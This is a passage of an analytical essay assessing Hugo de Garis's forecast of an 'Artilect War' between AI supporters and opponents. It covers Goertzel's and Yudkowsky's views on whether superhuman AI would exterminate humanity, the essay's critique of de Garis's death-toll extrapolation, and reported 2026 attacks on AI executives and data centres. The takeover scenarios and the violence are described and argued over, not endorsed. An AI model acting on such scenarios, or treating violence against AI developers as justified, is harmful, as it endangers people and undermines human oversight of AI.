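Still, the Institute's supporters could easily overlook that a solution on paper would not calm the Terrans unless they believed it. Few politicians could follow a proof about the goals of a superhuman machine, and they would have to take the word of Cosmists, who want the machine built. De Garis says in the 2001 draft that Terrans will accept only zero risk. If so, the war could happen even if the unpredictability premise is false.

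But zero risk is a strange standard for anyone prepared to start a war. Suppose a Terran leader wants only to minimise deaths among people now alive, and believes that a first strike would remove the danger completely. If the strike kills five million Cosmists in a world of ten billion people, it saves lives on average whenever the chance of extermination is above 1 in 2,000. If the Cosmists fight back and three billion people die, the chance has to be above 30 per cent. A leader who also counted future generations would strike at much lower odds. But for one who counted only the living, a safety case that cut the estimated risk to a few per cent would make a gigadeath war irrational, even if nobody was convinced that artilects were harmless.

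Steve Richfield, whose reply accompanies a reprint of the "drowned" section, was even harsher about Friendly AI than de Garis. He thought anyone who believed in it must be too stupid to build an intelligent machine and was therefore no threat. He worried instead that such people would divert resources and cause the government to regulate competent developers. 33rd Square concluded, more sensibly, that the Institute might well fail, but that it would be foolish to move towards artilects without at least trying to make them safe.

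### Goertzel's third position

Goertzel knew both sides well. He had written sympathetically about de Garis's work and had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, which helped fund his open-source AI project, OpenCog, in 2008. In his 2010 blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published, Goertzel rejects the view that anyone who builds advanced AI without a proof of its safety will probably wipe out humanity.

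He had found no clear argument for this view in print, so he assembled one from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
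4. Such an explosion would probably end badly unless the machine started from a provably friendly design.

Goertzel considers the first reasonably plausible. He doubts the others, and in particular he thinks human values are robust, since they have already changed a great deal. He accepts that AI could exterminate humanity but objects that this does not make it likely.

That objection has more force against Yudkowsky than against de Garis. De Garis never said that artilects would probably be hostile, and his Terrans go to war because nobody can rule out that they will be. Goertzel even gives the Terrans some support. He doubts that a provably safe AI is feasible, since any proof would depend on current physics and on a precise definition of "friendly" that nobody has. He also strongly suspects that a highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware will have to be somewhat unpredictable.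 He says his own GOLEM design might be provably safe but would need far too much computing power to be practical.

Goertzel disagrees with de Garis about how to respond. He wants researchers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video-game characters, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity could then decide with much better information whether to go ahead, pause, or build a limited "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. In the meantime, he worries more about malicious people using early AI. Goertzel builds such systems, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But it is a coherent way to accept much of the unpredictability premise without expecting a war, provided the early systems are safe to study and resemble the later ones closely enough. The second condition may be harder to meet, because a system too weak to do much harm cannot show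 how it would behave if it were stronger.

Goertzel wrote the post because people influenced by the Institute had been telling him they hoped his project would fail, so that he would not kill everybody. One commenter compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. The commenters were reasoning much as de Garis's Terrans do, though angry blog comments are far from a first strike. In 2012 de Garis accused transhumanists of being "childishly optimistic" and of refusing to face the danger. That complaint looks odd given this episode, because the people around the Singularity Institute were by then more pessimistic about unsafe AI than he was.

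### Yudkowsky's call for a halt

In 2000 Yudkowsky found Joy's proposal as absurd as de Garis's war. "Relinquishment? Cosmists versus Terrans?" he wrote, and asked what planet the two men had grown up on. But he called for a form of relinquishment himself in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the renamed Singularity Institute. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they urge governments to agree on an international halt.

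Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning resembles the argument de Garis took from evolutionary engineering. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. They go further than de Garis in treating extermination as the expected result, while he treats it as a risk that nobody can exclude. But they are less pessimistic in thinking that people could in principle learn to build a superintelligence safely, although they think nobody is close to knowing how and the first serious failure would leave no chance to try again.

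Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a third option, now says that it isn't available and that governments should stop people from building artilects until it is. This does not quite make him a Terran, because Terrans think humanity should never build them.

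## Is the war inevitable? Determinism and sensationalism

The halt Yudkowsky and Soares want is possible only if governments can stop people from building artilects. De Garis doubts they can do so for long, and expects the attempt to end in war. His premises about division, war and the death toll are forecasts of what people will do, so these are the premises open to the charge of technological determinism.

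### Strong pressures and certain outcomes

De Garis thinks the building of artilects cannot be stopped, for three reasons: human curiosity, the economic importance of an industry that makes intelligent machines, and military rivalry. On curiosity, he wrote that artilects are "inevitable, because we will choose to do it". In 2008 he expected China to overtake the United States as the dominant power, and Cosmism to become "an entrenched philosophy" in both countries' defence departments.

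This inevitability is odd because it depends on a choice. The larger problem is that all three pressures push towards building, so they support a forecast that artilects will arrive whatever the Terrans want. A war also requires a Terran movement strong enough to fight the world's largest industry and the armies of its two leading powers. The stronger the pressure to build, the harder it is to see where such a movement would get its weapons. In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans get them by seizing a world government, which he thinks is likely to exist by mid-century. The war then depends on two more uncertain events, the creation of that government and its seizure by the Terrans.

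Even a chain of likely steps can lead to an unlikely result. Suppose each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is then

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. To be 95 per cent sure of the war, de Garis would need to be about 99 per cent sure of every step. His own wording wavers. The abstract of the 2008 paper has a war that "will" kill billions, but further on the dispute "may lead to" such a war, and a page later the war is "likely". The weaker versions are easier to defend.

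The Cold War, de Garis's model for the conflict, is an awkward precedent for him because the superpowers never fought each other directly, though each armed camp was convinced that the other was a mortal danger. De Garis thinks a closing window of opportunity will force the Terrans to strike first, and the United States had a similar window. Only the United States had atomic bombs until 1949, and in those years and just after them some prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew, but no president did so. De Garis could reply that the Terrans will be trying to prevent extinction, a stronger motive than keeping a lead in weapons. That would make a first strike more likely than it was in 1949, but still far from certain.

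### A fated and happy ending

Religion may explain some of his confidence. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010), a scholar of religious studies, uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a group of popular works on robotics that includes de Garis's book and is led by those of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian writings in which God will soon defeat evil and establish a perfect kingdom, where the faithful receive glorified bodies. In the modern version, evolution takes God's place, the evil is the human body, which learns slowly and dies, and the faithful escape it by copying their minds into machines.

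In the old story, God has settled the ending in advance, and the ending is good. Geraci finds both features in the robotics books and cites de Garis for both, including his suggestion that the rise of supremely intelligent machines may be built into the laws of physics.

The reading fits de Garis's Cosmist side well. He openly calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion" and says its followers will feel they are building gods. It fits the rest of his thinking badly, because apocalyptic writings promise believers that they will be saved, whereas de Garis expects billions of people to die and doesn't know whether the survivors will share the planet with something that wants them dead. A religious ancestry doesn't make a forecast false, but it is a good reason to ask what guarantees the ending, since de Garis has only his three pressures to rely on and not God, as the scriptures do.

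Geraci also describes a different response to robots in Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas allow manufactured objects a share in the sacred. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories introduced their first robots, and people there have generally welcomed robots into public life without expecting them to replace humanity. This generalizes about a whole culture, and accepting factory robots is very different from accepting artilects. Still, the example counts against the premise that all of humanity must split in the same way, and de Garis could have observed it himself because he lived in Japan for most of the 1990s.

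### Goertzel's and Kurzweil's forecasts

Goertzel admired de Garis's engineering but found his politics "much less convincing". In the essay *Hugo de Garis*, he doubts that there will be another world war, and suspects that if there is one it will be about "old fashioned concerns like religion and money and national pride". He expects the argument between supporters and opponents of AI to become a huge part of public life, but thinks it will get mixed up with the other things people fight about.

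The two forecasts can be tested against each other. If de Garis is right, people's positions on whether to build artilects should increasingly override their other loyalties, as Cold War allegiances did. If Goertzel is right, people should quarrel about AI mainly over its effects on their jobs, their towns or their country's standing, and alliances should shift from one issue to the next.

Kurzweil does not expect humanity to split into two sides. In Geraci's account, he holds that people will upload their minds into machines and so share in whatever the machines become. He and de Garis argued about this in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*, with de Garis as the pessimist. De Garis replies that Terrans would refuse to merge with machines and would fight the Cyborgs too.

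De Garis is surely right that many people would refuse to merge with machines, but to kill those who merged, the Terrans would need to feel threatened by Cyborgs as well as disgusted by them. Kurzweil's argument also has a timing problem, because machines have become very capable while nobody can yet buy an implant that makes a healthy person cleverer. Merging therefore cannot settle the present argument about AI.

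### Extrapolating to billions

De Garis's evidence for gigadeath is a graph with three past wars on it. He puts the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. Between 1815 and 1945, a period of 130 years, the toll therefore rose 50- to 100-fold. If it does the same again by 2075, the range is

50 million × 50 = 2.5 billion

to

100 million × 100 = 10 billion.

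The upper figure is roughly the population demographers expect at that time. If the trend continued, deaths would soon exceed the number of people alive, so the curve cannot be a law of history.

The result also depends heavily on the starting point. Historians usually put deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at several million. If the starting figure is 5 million instead of 1 million, the toll rises only 10- to 20-fold by 1945, and the same method gives 500 million to 2 billion deaths by 2075. De Garis leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war that ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people by common estimates. Starting there, the toll rises 2.5- to 5-fold in 81 years, and that rate gives about 200 million to 1.3 billion deaths by 2075. Hunger and disease killed most of the Taiping victims, so better weapons explain little of that toll.

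The record since 1945 looks even worse for the graph. On de Garis's curve, a major war in 2026 should kill between 600 million and 1.8 billion people. The deadliest wars of the past eighty years, such as those in Korea, Vietnam and Congo, killed a few million each. He could fairly object that none of these was a major war in his sense, and that his claim is about how many people such a war would kill if it happened. But then the long gap without a major war is evidence against his premise that one will happen. For most of that time, governments have had weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and they have not used them on each other.

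Statisticians who study wars do not find a smooth rise. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson collected figures on wars in the first half of the 20th century and found many small wars and a very few that accounted for most of the deaths. Aaron Clauset fitted this kind of distribution to wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and reported in 2018 that a process with no trend in either direction could have produced both the world wars and the quiet since. By his fit, a war ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. This undermines de Garis's curve, but such a distribution would still lead one to expect an occasional war far worse than any before it.

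So the death-toll premise is reasonable as a claim about what would happen if there were a war, though the graph adds no support for it. A war fought with everything that late 21st-century states could build might well kill billions. Some estimates for a full nuclear war today are already that high, counting the famine afterwards.

### Audience votes and opinion polls

The evidence for an even split is even weaker. At the end of his talks, de Garis asks the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they decide to wipe it out. The vote is usually between 60/40 and 40/60. He thinks such a close split will make the dispute more bitter.

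People who attend a lecture on godlike machines don't represent the general public, whose opinion looks much less favourable to the Cosmists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that polls show most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future effects, generally because of more immediate worries such as automation at work or damage to human relationships. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

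The option of waiting for proof of safety matters more than the percentage. De Garis does not offer his audiences that option, which reduces a range of opinion to two camps. A Terran majority might also make war less likely than an even split would, because a majority can pass a law. De Garis would say that the Cosmists would ignore the law and carry on in secret, but that would take only a small, determined minority, so the audience votes don't support his argument.

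### The complaint about skulls

Bryan Moss, the mailing-list subscriber who blamed Bill Joy for the Discovery Channel film, came across it while changing channels at two in the morning. In his post, also titled *Hugo de Garis*, Moss recalls hearing a man say that people often ask if he is some sort of Frankenstein, and then, "Yes, I think I am." Moss says the film then showed the bomb, followed by human skulls, a ruined world and de Garis looking serious beside his brain machine. "Cue sensationalism," he wrote. He also found it disturbing that de Garis compared intelligence to explosives.

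De Garis was a willing participant. The notice from his website that Moss copied into the post describes three weeks of filming for ten minutes of television, at places including a First World War cemetery at Ypres and some "utterly bleak" mountains in Spain. He hoped several hundred million people would see it, and wondered whether they would find the message too fantastical. In 2008 he was still reprinting, under the heading "Quote and Publicity", a line from the film in which he says he will die peacefully in bed but fears for his grandchildren.

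De Garis defends himself by arguing that researchers have a duty to warn. "I feel I am part of the problem," he told Goertzel, explaining why he tried to "raise the alarm" in the world's media. Goertzel accepted this and admired de Garis's courage in taking on large questions that most of his colleagues avoided.

Readers of the 2005 book have been kinder than Moss was to the film, though reviews are hard to find. *Why “The Artilect War” by Hugo de Garis is a Must Read* is a favourable post on a personal blog by a self-described non-techie. *Countdown to Gigadeath*, an essay by an opponent of transhumanism, calls de Garis's future the "most gruesome" of those on offer and "also the most honest", and credits him with admitting what other enthusiasts leave out. But it considers an ordinary nuclear war with Russia or China about as likely, which is close to Goertzel's view.

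The skulls are a matter of taste and don't affect whether de Garis is right. His graph is weak however he presents it, and ominous music doesn't weaken his argument about unpredictable machines. His style affects the substance of his claim only when he says that the war "will" happen rather than that it "may". A duty to warn people about a danger doesn't justify overstating its probability, and someone who wants the public to choose gains nothing by telling them that the choice has already been made.

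### The predicted stages and the events of 2026

In 2012 de Garis expected "species dominance" to become a mainstream subject within two years. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, a profile accompanying an interview, reports that de Garis was relying on two films, one of which had hired him as a consultant. The subject became mainstream about a decade later because of real AI systems. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), which summarizes a June 2026 interview, describes him as impressed by those systems, still torn between the two sides and still warning of the war.

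In his 2008 paper, the sabotage and assassinations begin only after political parties have formed around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions.

The major parties have not divided in this way, although one Terran demand has reached the US Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, which has not become law. Many calls to slow down come from people building AI. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September but opposes a general pause. De Garis would recognise these mixed feelings, but he expected such people to end up on one side or the other.

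The violence looks more like de Garis's forecast. On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. He had written about "our impending extinction", according to a criminal complaint quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence from a counterterrorism centre at West Point, adds that he was reportedly carrying the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

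If the allegations are true, the accused man closely resembles the Terran of de Garis's book, who kills a few people to save the species, but he seems to have acted alone. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he apparently followed PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI says it is strictly nonviolent, and it banned his account after the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his mental health had also come up in court by July.

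Most other attackers had different reasons. Four days earlier, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) lists attacks by anarchist groups in Europe. One group set fire to the building site of an AI campus near Paris, and said the company involved was complicit in surveillance and in the war in Gaza. Another cut power cables in Berlin in January 2026, leaving 45,000 homes without electricity, in the name of resisting fossil fuels and power-hungry data centres. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September about ten people smashed the windows of an AI institute in Montreal, and one of them painted "burn the data centers" there.

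Lubrano sees attackers converging on similar targets without coordinating, and he expects more sabotage and possibly some imitation of the attack on Altman. He also shows that this kind of violence is older than capable AI. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people between 1978 and 1996, acting alone against technological society, and an extremist group killed a nanotechnology researcher in Mexico in 2011. Assassination and sabotage have gone on for almost fifty years without leading to a war, so they are poor evidence that one is coming.

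The wider protest movement is mostly peaceful and is about ordinary grievances. By early August 2026, police had arrested at least 37 people that year for protesting against data centres, most of them for breaking "petty rules" (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*). Some opponents have threatened local officials (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). The Soufan Center (2025), which studies security threats, found that online discussions about data centres often included calls to destroy the centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods.

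So far, events fit Goertzel's forecast better. People are fighting over AI, sometimes violently, but mostly because of jobs, electricity, surveillance and existing wars. De Garis predicted the targets more accurately than the motives, though the alleged attack on Altman shows that the motive he described also exists. It could become more common as machines improve. He also expected the war in the second half of the century, so events in 2026 could not refute his forecast.

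Another problem with the idea that the war is inevitable is that what happens next will depend partly on how governments respond. *Beyond Misuse* warns against treating violence over AI as inevitable. In its account, similar grievances have turned violent in the past when people saw tangible harm and thought they had no legitimate way to put it right. Opponents of data centres in the United States have a legitimate way to act through local votes. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and the opponents won nearly all of them.
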